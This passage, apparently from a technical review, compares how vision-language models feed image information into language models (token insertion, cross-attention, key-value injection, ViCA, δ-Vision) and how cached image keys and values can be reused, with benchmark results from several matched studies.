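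SAISA averaged 62.4 over seven tests, compared with 61.0 for LLaVA-1.5. That average leaves out TextVQA, MME and SEED-Bench (another broad multiple-choice test), and SAISA scored lower on all three. On MMVP, the test of CLIP-blind pairs, SAISA scored 26.0% and LLaVA-1.5 24.7%, both close to chance. The seven-test average also rose with four other combinations of encoder and language model, but with Mistral most of the gain came from OK-VQA, where both versions answered "Unanswerable" to most questions.

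The next table compares LVIDA, EE-MLLM and SAISA with token-insertion models that have the same language model, encoder and training data. Each cell gives the score with token insertion, then with the alternative. The evaluation methods differ, so the TextVQA scores are comparable only within a row.

| System and language model | TextVQA | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVIDA, TinyLlama 1.1B | 49.6 → 44.1 | 58.6 → 59.2 | 86.3 → 85.7 |
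| LVIDA, Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7 → 50.6 | 59.6 → 59.6 | 86.7 → 86.6 |
| LVIDA, Llama 3.2 3B | 55.3 → 54.4 | 62.5 → 61.4 | 86.9 → 86.6 |
| LVIDA, Vicuna 7B | 63.7 → 61.4 | 63.3 → 62.4 | 86.6 → 87.4 |
| EE-MLLM, Vicuna 7B, 336 pixels | 46.1 → 43.3 | – | – |
| EE-MLLM, Vicuna 7B, 672 pixels | 61.7 → 60.1 | – | – |
| SAISA, Vicuna 7B | 58.2 → 56.8 | 62.0 → 60.9 | 86.8 → 87.2 |

TextVQA scores fell in all seven comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.5 points, while POPE scores changed by at most a point. A word in a photograph often spans several patches, so reading it may depend on interactions between patches that these designs remove. The FFN updates may also matter, as EE-MLLM's aligner test suggests.

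Results on MME are less consistent. LVIDA lowered the score by 78 to 187 points with the three smaller language models and raised it by 60 with Vicuna. The Vicuna models also trained on several million examples from LLaVA-OneVision's data, while the smaller ones used LLaVA-1.5's, so either model size or training data could explain the difference.

### Fixed tokens at a few layers: ViCA

ViCA projects the image once into visual tokens $X$ and reuses them in every layer where the text attends to the image. Each such layer $l$ computes keys $K_v = XW_{K,l}$ and values $V_v = XW_{V,l}$ with the language model's own matrices. All other layers process only text. Liu and colleagues call this design cross-attention, although it adds no attention layers and uses one softmax over image and text together.

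They chose the layers by experiment. In a trained LLaVA-1.5, they disabled text-to-image attention layer by layer on TextVQA questions and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. The measure was the KL divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

where $p$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $p'$ the distribution after the change. In the 7B model, counting from zero, they settled on layers 0, 1, 7 to 11, and 14. They then trained a new model in LLaVA's usual two stages, with the image available only at those eight layers, and it kept about 98% of LLaVA-1.5's accuracy.

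All eight layers are in the first half of the network. This is hard to reconcile with LVIDA, where performance dropped sharply when injection stopped halfway, although the LVIDA test used a much smaller language model.

### Predicting each layer's visual state: δ-Vision

δ-Vision starts from a finished token-insertion model and freezes all of it. Lei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just MLPs*, add a small adapter to each layer, which produces the image vectors for that layer:

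$$M_l = E + \phi(ED_l)\,U_l$$

$E$ holds the projected visual tokens, and $\phi$ is a smooth activation function. $D_l$ shrinks each vector from width $d$ to a much smaller width $r$, and $U_l$ expands it again. For example, if $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 128, an adapter has about a million weights. The adapter's correction can move a visual token in at most $r$ independent directions, but $M_l$ is not confined to those directions because it still includes the original token. The layer's frozen normalisation and its key and value matrices then process $M_l$ as they would an ordinary visual token.

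$U_l$ starts at zero, so at first $M_l = E$ and every layer receives the same fixed tokens. Training then adjusts the adapters to bring the adapted model's next-token probabilities closer to the original model's when both receive the same image, question and beginning of a reference answer. $M_l$ only has to lead to the same output, so it can differ from the original visual states.

In another version, each adapter corrects the previous layer's vectors:

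$$M_l = M_{l-1} + \phi(M_{l-1}D_l)\,U_l$$

The corrections then build up from layer to layer, somewhat as they do in the full model. This version averaged 75.4 over nine tests, slightly above the 74.4 for the version that always starts from $E$ but below the 80.1 for the original Qwen3-VL-4B.

### Positions and the mask

Llama and Vicuna use rotary position embeddings, but LVIDA rotates only the text's queries and keys, on the grounds that the encoder's patch vectors already encode each patch's location. An unrotated key is the same as a key at position zero, so LVIDA effectively puts every patch at position zero. Rotation then gives no information about the order of the patches and would not help tell several images apart. The distance from the image to the newest word also grows as the answer gets longer. The shared position in mPLUG-Owl3 does help tell images apart, because it follows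 each image's place in the text.

The mask has to treat image keys and text keys differently. A text token may attend to every patch of an image that precedes it, but only to text up to and including its own position. With 576 patches followed by 20 text tokens, the first text token can attend to 577 keys, the next to 578, and the last to all 596. The permitted cells in this 20-by-596 mask form a trapezoid.

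Fast attention software must align this shape correctly. If the usual triangle started at the top left of the grid, the first text token could attend only to the first patch, and the last only to the first 20. ViCA therefore uses FlashAttention, a widely used attention program that can align the triangle with the bottom right corner. This works when the image comes before all the text. If some text precedes the image, the mask must also hide the image from that text.

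### Why reusing a cached image is a different matter

KV-cache reuse also supplies stored image keys and values to a language model, but it is a way of running an existing model faster. For instance, when someone asks several questions about the same contract, reusing stored results can avoid processing its pages again for each question. The software can always reuse the encoder's output, because the encoder processes each image separately. In a token-insertion model, however, the visual tokens attend to everything before them, so their keys and values from the second layer onwards depend on the earlier text and images.

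*Where and How to Prune* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in GUI agents, which take screenshots as input and output clicks and typing. On one benchmark, the prompt contains the instruction, the current screenshot, and the last two screenshots with the actions taken. At first, each new prompt only adds to the end of the previous one, so the stored keys and values remain valid. At the fourth step, screenshot 0 drops out and screenshot 1 moves up to follow the instruction directly. The stored keys and values of screenshot 1 no longer match the prompt, because the model computed them when screenshot 0 came before screenshot 1.

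Strict reuse draws on the cache only for the part of the prompt that is identical from the beginning. With Qwen3-VL-2B, it barely changed the share of correct steps, which was 50.6% on Mind2Web (tasks on websites) and 70.1% on AITW (tasks on Android phones), compared with 50.3% and 70.4% without reuse. Segment-level reuse kept using the stored screenshots and actions after the window had moved, and accuracy fell to 23.9% on Mind2Web and 54.3% on AITW. The screenshots had also moved to new positions, which may account for some of the loss. Segment-level reuse also saved little time. The AITW run took 105 minutes, compared with 109 without any cache and 96 when Li and colleagues reused only the encoder's output.

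Key-value injection avoids this failure. In all five systems above, the image's keys and values depend only on the image and the trained weights, so software could store them once and reuse them after any text, changing at most their position.

For token-insertion models, the usual repair is to recompute some of the visual tokens in the new prompt and reuse the rest. VLCache chooses the earliest tokens of each image. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VLCACHE*, argue that errors build up along the sequence, and write the error at token $k$ as

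$$e_k = e_k^{\text{self}}+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}e_{(i,k)}$$

where $e_{(i,k)}$ is the error that reaches token $k$ from the reused token $i$. Correcting an early token therefore also reduces the error in many later ones. VLCache recomputes about 2–5% of the visual tokens on average, with a larger share in the early layers. The share can never rise with depth, because recomputing a token in one layer requires its fresh vector from the layer below. VLCache also stores keys before rotation, so it can apply the right positions when an image moves.

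Reuse alone lowered scores less in the tests by Qin and colleagues than in the GUI study. Over eleven benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 74.48 with full computation, 74.04 with reuse alone and 74.49 after recomputing 3.5% of the visual tokens. Some losses were harder to recover. On ChartQA, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 74.6 with full computation and 68.9 with reuse alone. Recomputing 4% of the tokens raised the score only to 69.4, and recomputing 30% raised it to 70.9.

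CONDUIT chooses tokens according to the new question. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CONDUIT*, start from the fact that an outdated token matters only if the text attends to it and its value is large enough to affect the result. They give token $t$ in image $j$ the score

$$\hat{s}_t = s_t\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g}$$

where $s_t$ is the attention from the question to the token, multiplied by the length of its stored value vector and averaged over the layers. The fraction compares the average attention to the tokens of image $j$ with the average across all the images. It shifts the effort towards the pages that seem relevant to the question. CONDUIT then recomputes the 10% of visual tokens with the highest scores.

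Across three models and five datasets, many of them long documents and slides, reuse without repair lost 8.1 points on average, and CONDUIT reduced the loss to 1.0. The loss was largest on InfoSeek, which asks for facts about what a picture shows. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 54.5 to 32.5 there with plain reuse and recovered to 49.4 with CONDUIT. MPIC, an older method that recomputes the first tokens of each stored segment, scored almost as well on InfoSeek (49.1) but averaged 55.3 over the five datasets, compared with 58.7 for CONDUIT.

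Chen and colleagues also ran four tests with one image per prompt. Plain reuse lowered the average score by less than a point with each Qwen model and not at all with InternVL3-9B, so most of the loss seems to come from prompts with several images.

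## Which design scores higher when data and training are matched?

Published scores don't isolate the effect of choosing token insertion over cross-attention. As Dai, Lee and colleagues point out in *NVLM* (2024), open models also differ in their language models, image encoders and, most importantly, training data. These scores make token insertion look far better. For example, IDEFICS-80B, an open reproduction of Flamingo that uses cross-attention, has a reputation for being well behind LLaVA-1.5-13B at answering questions about images, even though its language model is about five times as large.

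Some of these differences can outweigh the choice of design. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, a 34B token-insertion model scored 52.9 on DocVQA when each page entered as a single 448-pixel image, and 87.4 when each page was split into tiles with a short text tag before each tile. Tiling also gives the language model up to seven times as many visual tokens, so resolution and token count change together.

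The language model and the training data also affect scores. In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) replaced Llama 1 with Mistral, a newer model of the same size, and the average score on four tests rose by 5.1 points. Dai and colleagues used a more varied data mixture than LLaVA-1.5's in the projector-only stage, and the OCRBench score rose from 760 to 806.

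A matched comparison holds all of this fixed and trains each design separately. The two designs still can't be matched in every respect, because a cross-attention bridge adds more weights and token insertion needs more memory per image.

### Frozen and adapted language models

Laurençon and colleagues ran their comparison while designing the 8-billion-parameter Idefics2 at Hugging Face. They trained both designs on the same amount of data and averaged each design's scores on VQA-v2, TextVQA, OK-VQA and COCO captioning, with four worked examples in each prompt. In the first round, they froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the new parts. In the second, they also adapted both networks with LoRA.

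| What training changes | Token insertion | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new parts | 60.3 | 66.7 |
| The new parts, plus LoRA in both networks | 69.5 | 67.3 |

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a network's original weights in place and learns a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ is an original matrix, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin trained matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. After training, software can add the correction to $W$, so the adapted model needs no more compute to run than the original.

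Cross-attention scored higher than token insertion when both networks were frozen, but lower once they were adapted with LoRA. The paper's text and table don't quite agree on the numbers. In the text, cross-attention leads by 7 points with frozen networks, and LoRA adds 12.9 points to token insertion and 0.6 to cross-attention. The scores in the table put the lead at 6.4 points and the LoRA gains at 9.2 and 0.6.

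The likely reason is that the two designs have trainable weights in different places. With a frozen language model, token insertion can change only the vectors that enter the first layer, and every attention matrix and FFN then processes them with weights trained on text. A cross-attention bridge has trained layers at many depths, with their own FFNs, so it can learn a different use of the image at each depth. In this experiment it had 2 billion trainable weights, 1.3 billion more than token insertion. LoRA lets token insertion adapt every layer to visual tokens, while the bridge could already largely adapt to the image at many depths.

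Laurençon and colleagues propose much the same explanation, that training too small a share of the weights limited token insertion's score. Another of their results fits this explanation. The token-insertion model in the table has a resampler, which reduces 729 vectors per image to 64. With both networks frozen, removing the resampler lowered the score from 60.3 to 51.8. The resampler adds trainable weights, but it also shortens the sequence, and either change could have raised the score.

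The reversal is based on a lead of 2.2 points, less than half of what the better language model added. It also doesn't cover full fine-tuning, because training diverged when Laurençon and colleagues unfroze everything in the token-insertion model, even with a much lower learning rate. They applied LoRA to the encoder and the language model at once, so it is unclear which adaptation made the difference.

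However, freezing the language model doesn't always favour cross-attention. In *Improved Baselines for Data-efficient Perceptual Augmentation of LLMs*, Vallaeys, Shukor and colleagues (2024) kept both networks frozen, trained each model directly on the task used to test it, and got the opposite order. They compared a linear projection of all the image vectors, a small transformer that first pools the vectors into a few tokens, and a narrow cross-attention module. The scores are averages of five runs, given as CIDEr for captions and as percentages for VQA-v2.

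| Training data | All tokens inserted | Pooled tokens inserted | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 136.3 | 131.3 | 130.1 |
| 1% of COCO captions | 83.7 | 87.1 | 81.4 |
| VQA-v2 | 73.4 | 70.1 | 69.5 |
| 1% of VQA-v2 | 48.0 | 48.3 | 41.7 |

The cross-attention bridge in the Idefics2 experiment had 2 billion trainable weights, while the one in Vallaeys and colleagues' model had 17.9 million. Their module shrinks the text and image vectors to a small width, computes attention at that width, and expands the result. It also appears only in the second half of the language model. In ViCA, the layers where text attention to the image mattered most were all in the first half, so the placement may also have reduced accuracy.

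Training the cross-attention model was also unstable in most settings with little data, and the paper has no complete results for it on six of the ten tasks. Its overall score was 36.9, compared with 97.4 for inserting all the tokens, but each of those six tasks was counted as zero. On the four tasks with results, it averaged about 92% of the best score.

Vallaeys and colleagues also tested a method closely related to key-value injection, which places image tokens in intermediate layers and discards them after one layer. It scored 90.7 overall, compared with 95.7 for a similar model that inserted the pooled tokens at the first layer. The gap may not be due entirely to the injection method, because the later-injection model also took its features from several encoder layers instead of one.

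Together, the two studies suggest that when the language model is frozen, cross-attention scores higher only if the bridge is large and has enough training data.

### Three designs at 72 billion parameters

Dai and colleagues, at NVIDIA, compared the designs at a much larger scale and trained the language model in the second stage. Their three main models all start from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a text model from Alibaba, and use the same frozen image encoder and datasets. NVLM-D inserts visual tokens. NVLM-X has ten gated cross-attention layers and no resampler. NVLM-H, the hybrid, inserts a small overview of the whole picture and supplies the detailed tiles through cross-attention. The overview and each of up to six tiles are encoded as 256 vectors, so every design starts with up to 1,792 vectors per image.

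The table includes three tests not mentioned earlier. MMMU has college-level questions with pictures from many subjects, MathVista has math problems with figures, and RealWorldQA has questions about everyday scenes.

| Test | Token insertion | Cross-attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 92.6 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| ChartQA | 86.0 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| OCRBench | 853 | 828 | 831 |
| TextVQA | 82.1 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
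| AI2D | 85.2 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 69.7 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| VQA-v2 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| MathVista | 65.2 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| MMMU (validation) | 59.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 |

Token insertion beat cross-attention on all nine tests, but its lead varied widely. It was 0.2 points on VQA-v2, which asks about ordinary photographs, and 9.7 points on DocVQA. In smaller versions with a 34B language model, the gap on DocVQA was almost the same (89.1 against 79.2), but cross-attention did better on MMMU, with 54.0 against 52.1.

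The training settings were similar but not identical. In the second stage at 72B, token insertion ran for 40,000 steps of 128 examples and cross-attention for 20,000 steps of 256, so both processed about 5.1 million examples. The hybrid processed twice as many, so its small leads on MMMU and MathVista are hard to attribute to the design. The peak learning rate for token insertion was a fifth of the rate for the other two. At 34B, cross-attention processed twice as many examples as token insertion and still scored lower on documents, so a shortage of training examples probably doesn't explain that gap.

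Image resolution may help explain which design scores higher. When the 34B models received each page as one 448-pixel image, cross-attention scored 62.3 on DocVQA and token insertion scored 52.9. With tiles and tags, token insertion scored higher, at 87.4 against 80.9. The cross-attention runs had again processed twice as many examples, so the gains are more informative than the absolute scores. Adding tiles and tags raised token insertion by 34.5 points and cross-attention by 18.6.

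One possible reason is that the encoder processes each tile separately. Inside NVLM-D's language model, visual tokens from one tile can attend to those from earlier tiles, which may help the model piece together a table or line of text that crosses a seam. In NVLM-X, vectors from different tiles never interact directly. The hybrid puts the overview in the token sequence but not the detailed tiles, and it scores almost the same as NVLM-X on DocVQA, which is consistent with this explanation. This is a conjecture, though, and the three models differ in other ways.

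Cross-attention models can score above the low eighties on DocVQA. Dai and colleagues list 92.2 for Meta's 70B Llama 3 with vision, which uses cross-attention and a frozen language model. Meta used different data and trained its encoder, so the score doesn't show which design is better, but it does mean that much of NVLM-X's deficit on documents might be avoidable.

Freezing the language model lowered NVLM-X's scores on tests that involve reading text. When Dai and colleagues at NVIDIA froze it during the second stage of training, DocVQA fell from 82.9 to 76.4, ChartQA from 82.9 to 76.2 and OCRBench from 828 to 722, while VQA-v2 barely changed (85.2 to 85.3). This may help explain why LoRA added so little to cross-attention in the Idefics2 experiment, where only one of the four tests was about reading text.

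NVIDIA preserved the language model's abilities on text without freezing it, by mixing carefully selected text-only examples into the second stage of training. The original language model averaged 79.8 on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. NVLM-D averaged 84.1 and NVLM-X 82.3, while LLaVA-OneVision 72B, built on the same language model, dropped to 73.5. Training the language model along with the image connection can therefore damage its performance on text, but models that use token insertion can avoid the damage.

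### Five differences between the designs

*CASA* comes from Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, and breaks the comparison into parts. Suppose an image with vectors $y_{1\dots N}$ arrives after text token $K$, and write $A(x_T \mid \cdot)$ for the attention output of a later text token $x_T$ over the listed vectors. With token insertion, that token attends to everything before it in one operation:

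$$A(x_T \mid x_{1\dots K},\, y_{1\dots N},\, x_{K+1\dots T})$$

The cross-attention that Böhle and colleagues study runs alongside self-attention in the same layer, and the layer adds the two outputs:

$$A(x_T \mid x_{1\dots T}) + A'(x_T \mid y_{1\dots N})$$

The prime marks a second set of attention weights. Böhle and colleagues identify five differences between these two arrangements (D1 to D5) and describe changes that remove them.

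- D1, extra weights: cross-attention has its own matrices for queries, keys, values and output. It can share those of self-attention instead.
- D2, separate attention: text tokens attend to the image and to other text in two operations, and image vectors usually carry no information about their position relative to the text. A joint version uses one softmax over the image and the text that follows it, with positions for both.
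- D3, extra layers: cross-attention adds attention layers to the model. It can replace some of the existing self-attention layers instead, such as every second one.
- D4, fixed image vectors: neither the FFNs nor attention update the image.
- D5, no image history: as in Flamingo, text tokens attend only to the latest image.

Removing all five differences turns cross-attention into token insertion. If a single image comes before all the text, removing only the first three gives key-value injection, because the layer then has shared weights and joint attention and replaces ordinary self-attention. D4 is then the only remaining difference from token insertion that matters, because D5 has no effect with only one image.

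Böhle and colleagues tested part of D4 in a small experiment with joint-attention layers and a frozen encoder. Passing the image vectors through the language model's FFNs raised the average score on three document and chart tests from 55.7 to 58.1, and on two tests of reading text in photographs from 64.1 to 66.6. The average on general questions fell from 44.1 to 43.2.

### Two versions of the Kyutai result

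Böhle and colleagues trained both designs from Helium1-2B, Kyutai's text-only language model, on the same public datasets. They took the image encoder from Qwen2.5-VL and trained its last four layers. They also trained the language model, and initialized the cross-attention layers as copies of its self-attention layers. Images could be as large as 952 by 952 pixels, which gives 1,156 vectors after merging. Token insertion needed more memory, so they trained it on sequences half as long and doubled the batch size to keep the number of tokens per update the same.

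In the version of March 2026, plain cross-attention came out 1.5% below token insertion on average over nine tests. This is a relative drop and not a difference in points. For each test, one takes the gap between the scores as a share of the token-insertion score, and then averages the shares:

$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\frac{s_i^{\text{insertion}}-s_i^{\text{cross}}}{s_i^{\text{insertion}}}$$

Most of the gap comes from two tests. Cross-attention scored 75.9 on ChartQA, compared with 80.0 for token insertion, and 51.8 on InfographicVQA, compared with 55.3. These are relative drops of about 5% and 6%, while the average drop on the other seven tests was about 0.3%.

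The first version, from December 2025, instead presented the joint attention of D2, under the name CASA, as the main advance and reported that ordinary cross-attention did badly even with identical training. In shortened training runs, two cross-attention models, one of them gated, averaged 30.0 and 32.0 on the document and chart tests, compared with 66.6 for the best joint-attention model and 72.3 for token insertion. By March, the same group reported that simple cross-attention is far more competitive than earlier work had suggested.

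On general questions about images, the two December cross-attention models averaged 59.8 and 60.4, slightly more than token insertion's 58.6, but their document scores were less than half as high. This looks more like a fault in those particular models than a limit of the design, and the March result also suggests this.

In the December paper, Böhle and colleagues attributed the advantage of joint attention to its single softmax, which acts as a built-in gate by letting a text token put weight on itself instead of the image. As evidence, they blocked each token from attending to itself in a trained model. The AI2D score fell from 75.1 to 37.7 and the DocVQA score from 88.9 to 72.5. Blocking a random earlier text token instead lowered the scores only to 62.5 and 84.3.

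This shows that the trained model relied on attention to itself, but not that a model trained without that attention would do worse, because that model could learn another way to limit the image's influence. Plain cross-attention already has one, because a separate self-attention layer still runs beside it.

The token insertion scores also changed between versions. Each table cell gives the score with token insertion, then the score with the alternative, which was joint attention in December and cross-attention in March.

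| Version and starting model | InfographicVQA | Average relative drop, nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Helium1-2B | 61.8 → 48.6 | 7% |
| March 2026, Helium1-2B | 55.3 → 51.8 | 1.5% |
| December 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.6 → 59.6 | about 5% |
| March 2026, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 75.1 → 57.4 | 6.8% |

With Helium1, the gap on InfographicVQA shrank by 9.7 points, about two thirds of it because token insertion scored lower. The March comparison is better matched in one respect, because the December models trained at different resolutions, up to 896 pixels square for joint attention and 672 for token insertion. But if the March token-insertion model was weaker than it could have been, the true gap on infographics is wider than 3.5 points. The 1.5% figure is probably best treated as the low end of a range.

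The last two rows come from a different experiment. Böhle and colleagues took Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a finished model that inserts visual tokens, froze its language model, and trained new attention layers to supply the image instead. The December version recovered most of the original performance, with TextVQA falling from 79.2 to 77.4 and ChartQA from 83.5 to 82.4. Most of the gains came within the first 20,000 training steps. InfographicVQA was the exception in both versions, losing 17.7 points in the March version.

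That loss overstates how much cross-attention itself lowers scores. Alibaba trained the original model for token insertion, on far more data, and the language model was frozen during the conversion. The Helium1 comparison is a fairer test of the two designs. The Qwen experiment is more useful to someone who wants to convert an existing token-insertion model.

Even the larger December gap is much smaller than the gap between published models. In Böhle and colleagues' tests, the 2B version of mPLUG-Owl3 scored 48.2 on DocVQA, and their token-insertion model of about the same size scored 89.1. Their joint-attention model, trained on the same data as the token-insertion model, scored 83.7. Most of the 41-point gap therefore seems to come from training and resolution, though mPLUG-Owl3's attention layers also differ from those in the joint-attention model.

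Kyutai's project page for *CASA* gives the revised conclusion, but its accuracy tables still show the December numbers, so readers can easily match the conclusion with the wrong figures. The page limits this conclusion to models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It also says the remaining gap on documents and infographics can, in some applications, justify the extra resources token insertion needs.

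That broadly matches NVIDIA's results at 72B, where the two designs scored nearly the same on photographs and differed most on documents. NVIDIA's gap on DocVQA was larger, perhaps partly because of the encoder. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder processes an image at its own resolution instead of in separate tiles, so a cross-attention model built on it has less need to combine information across tiles.

### Fewer tokens in the sequence

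Compressing the image first can reduce the resources needed for token insertion without moving the image outside the sequence. Böhle and colleagues tested this in the December version with a Q-Former that reduced each image, which had up to 576 vectors in training, to 128 or 32 tokens. The table groups the nine tests by type and includes the joint-attention model that runs in parallel with self-attention, which needed no compression.

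| Model, with shortened training | Documents and charts | Text in photographs | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token insertion, all tokens | 72.3 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| Token insertion, 128 tokens | 62.7 | 70.8 | 57.8 |
| Token insertion, 32 tokens | 56.0 | 67.0 | 56.9 |
| Joint attention, all image vectors | 66.4 | 72.3 | 57.6 |

Compressing the image, even to 32 tokens, hardly lowered scores on general questions. On documents and charts, compressing it to 128 tokens lowered scores by 9.6 points, while keeping every vector but moving the image out of the sequence lowered them by 5.9. The number of vectors the text can attend to may therefore matter more for fine detail than whether those vectors are in the sequence.

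Laurençon and colleagues viewed compression more favourably. Their resampler raised the average score in the frozen setting, and 128 tokens did no better than 64 (71.2 against 71.7). But three of their four tests were about photographs, where Böhle and colleagues also found that compression did little harm. In Vallaeys and colleagues' frozen models, pooling the image into a few tokens slightly improved the OK-VQA score, from 36.2 to 37.7, but cut the TextVQA score from 31.3 to 23.0.

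A resampler can hurt a cross-attention bridge in the same way. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a small Flamingo-style model on 30,000 scanned documents to see whether it could memorise them. The training loss stayed near 0.4 after many passes through the data with the Perceiver Resampler, but reached zero in the same number of steps without it. They suspect that the resampler mixes up the positions of the patches, which a model needs to transcribe a page. The resampler therefore put Flamingo and the bridges modelled on it at a disadvantage on documents, independently of the cross-attention inside the language model.

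## Do image tokens need to be processed inside the language model?

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attention and FFN updates to visual tokens account for about 84% of the language model's computation on an image. Key-value injection skips these updates, and researchers disagree about how much that reduces accuracy.

ViCA, a version of LLaVA-1.5 retrained without updates to the image tokens, scored almost as well as the original on most tests. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, University of Surrey, 2026) compared token insertion, a cross-attention bridge and key-value injection, all trained in the same way. Token insertion did best, especially at reading text and on video. Both results probably hold for the tests used. A retrained language model seems to need little visual processing for ordinary photographs, but more for reading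 text.

### Removing the updates from LLaVA-1.5

Liu and colleagues, who developed ViCA, first removed visual updates from the already trained LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then repeated LLaVA's two training stages without the updates from the start. The table gives average scores over nine tests as percentages of the original model's average. Layer numbers start at zero.

| Visual updates removed | Without retraining | After retraining |
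|---|---|---|
| Attention, in all layers | 91.7% | 100.2% |
| Attention, except in layers 6–11 | 98.3% | – |
| FFN, in all layers | 71.2% | 99.2% |
| FFN, except in layers 5–11 | 96.8% | 100.5% |
| FFN, except in layers 5, 7 and 9 | – | 100.5% |
| Both, in all layers | – | 98.8% |

During training, LLaVA-1.5's later layers received visual tokens that earlier layers had already processed, so their key and value matrices were not trained on unprocessed ones. Scores without retraining therefore measure how much the model relies on that processing. Retraining lets the projector and the language model adapt to fixed visual tokens, so scores after retraining measure how well a similar model can perform without it.

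LLaVA-1.5 relies heavily on its FFN updates. When Liu and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to the image in any layer, the average fell to 46.2%, roughly what the model scores without the image. The image therefore adds about 54 points. Removing the FFN updates alone loses 29 of them, but retraining recovers nearly all of that loss.

The retrained scores lie within two points of each other, and three of the five are above 100%. Random variation between training runs probably accounts for part of this. But in their work on SAISA, Yuan and colleagues also measured a slight gain when they removed only the attention among visual tokens, so that attention seems to be unnecessary at LLaVA-1.5's resolution.

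Versions retrained without either update kept 100.3% of the original performance at 3 billion parameters, 98.8% at 7 billion and 97.4% at 13 billion. The loss may not grow with model size, because one test raises the 3B average. The 3B score on the Chinese version of MMBench rose from 28.6 to 34.9, while six of the other eight scores fell. Without the Chinese test, the 3B average is 97.6%.

The models also got worse at reading text, which is hard to see in these averages because only one of the nine tests, TextVQA, focuses on it. TextVQA scores fell at every size, from 48.6 to 46.8, from 58.2 to 56.6, and from 61.2 to 58.2. POPE scores changed by at most 0.1 points.

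Liu and colleagues also ran harder tests, but only on the complete ViCA, in which text tokens can attend to the image in just eight layers. The next table compares this version with the original 7B model. The RefCOCO scores are for one part of that test.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ViCA |
|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (per cent) | 31.4 | 28.7 |
| AI2D | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| RealWorldQA | 55.8 | 51.2 |
| InfographicVQA | 20.4 | 19.4 |
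| RefCOCO, by the centre of the box | 92.0 | 81.5 |
| RefCOCO, by the overlap of the boxes | 63.1 | 40.9 |

ViCA usually finds the right object but often draws an inaccurate box around it. Removing the updates and restricting attention to eight layers could each contribute to these losses, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The small drop on InfographicVQA is not very reassuring either, because the original model answered only a fifth of the questions correctly, so its score had little room to fall.

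### The layers where text uses the image

An update to a visual token in layer 20 can affect the answer only if some text token attends to the image after layer 20. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, text tokens get most of what they use from the image well before then. When Liu and colleagues allowed attention to the image only in layers 0, 1, 7 to 11 and 14, the model kept 93.5% of its performance without retraining, compared with 63.0% when they allowed it only in the other 24 layers.

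This explains why late updates to the visual tokens can be large and still have little effect on the output. Attention changed the tokens noticeably in layers 6 to 17, and the FFNs changed them noticeably in layers 5 to 31. But removing the updates after layer 11 hardly changed the model's output probabilities.

The important layers differ between models. In the 3B version of LLaVA-1.5, they are layers 0, 1, 14, 15, 18, 19 and 21 to 23 out of 32, so five of the nine are in the second half. LVIDA's sharp losses when injection stopped halfway were measured in a 1-billion-parameter model. If small models tend to use the image later, those losses are easier to reconcile with ViCA.

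Lei and colleagues, who developed δ-Vision, found that Qwen3-VL-4B relies on the image mainly in its middle layers. Blocking attention to the image in layers 13 to 22 lowered its RealWorldQA score from 71.2 to 45.9, about as far as blocking it in every layer (46.1). Blocking it in the first ten or the last ten layers had no such effect (72.9 and 71.1). The visual tokens in this model pass through 13 layers before text tokens depend on them heavily, whereas in LLaVA-1.5-7B text tokens use the image from the first layer. Updates to the visual tokens could therefore matter more in Qwen3-VL, which makes it a harder test of whether a model can do without them.

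### Approximating the updates in Qwen3-VL

δ-Vision leaves Qwen3-VL-4B frozen and averages 74.4 on nine tests, compared with 80.1 for the original model. When Lei and colleagues supplied the same projected visual tokens to every layer, without trained adapters, the average was only 60.7. The adapters therefore recover about 70% of the loss, after 35 minutes of training on eight GPUs.

The training method made a considerable difference. Adapters trained on the reference answers alone, without the original model's output probabilities, reached only 68.9. Wider adapters tended to do slightly better, so fixed weights with low-compute corrections can probably score above 74.4.

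Scores fell much more on some tests than on others. POPE fell from 89.3 to 87.6 and VQA-v2 from 80.9 to 78.0, but ScienceQA fell from 93.3 to 82.3. MMStar, a multiple-choice test whose questions are meant to require the image, fell from 64.9 to 54.4. Corrections that take little compute seem to be enough for simple questions about photographs but less adequate for diagrams and harder questions. None of the nine tests is about documents. The 80.1 baseline is for a slightly reduced Qwen3-VL, because Lei and colleagues turned off DeepStack, which feeds features from several depths of the encoder into different layers of the language model.

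Across six other models, δ-Vision kept between 91% and 96% of the original average score. For LLaVA-1.5-7B it kept 94%, while Liu and colleagues kept 98.8% with completely fixed visual tokens. Seven of the nine tests were the same in both evaluations. The main difference is that Liu and colleagues retrained the language model, which apparently helps more than giving each layer better visual tokens.

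Lei and colleagues offer another argument that full processing is wasteful. Blocking attention to the image in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B lowered its MMStar score from 64.9 to 25.6, about the level of guessing. Restoring only the 128 main directions of what that attention had contributed brought the score back to 64.6, so the text needs only a small part of what each layer could supply. However, the model had computed those directions from fully processed visual tokens, and a simple result can still take a lot of computation to find. The adapters are a more direct test because they work without that processing, and they leave a gap of 5.7 points.

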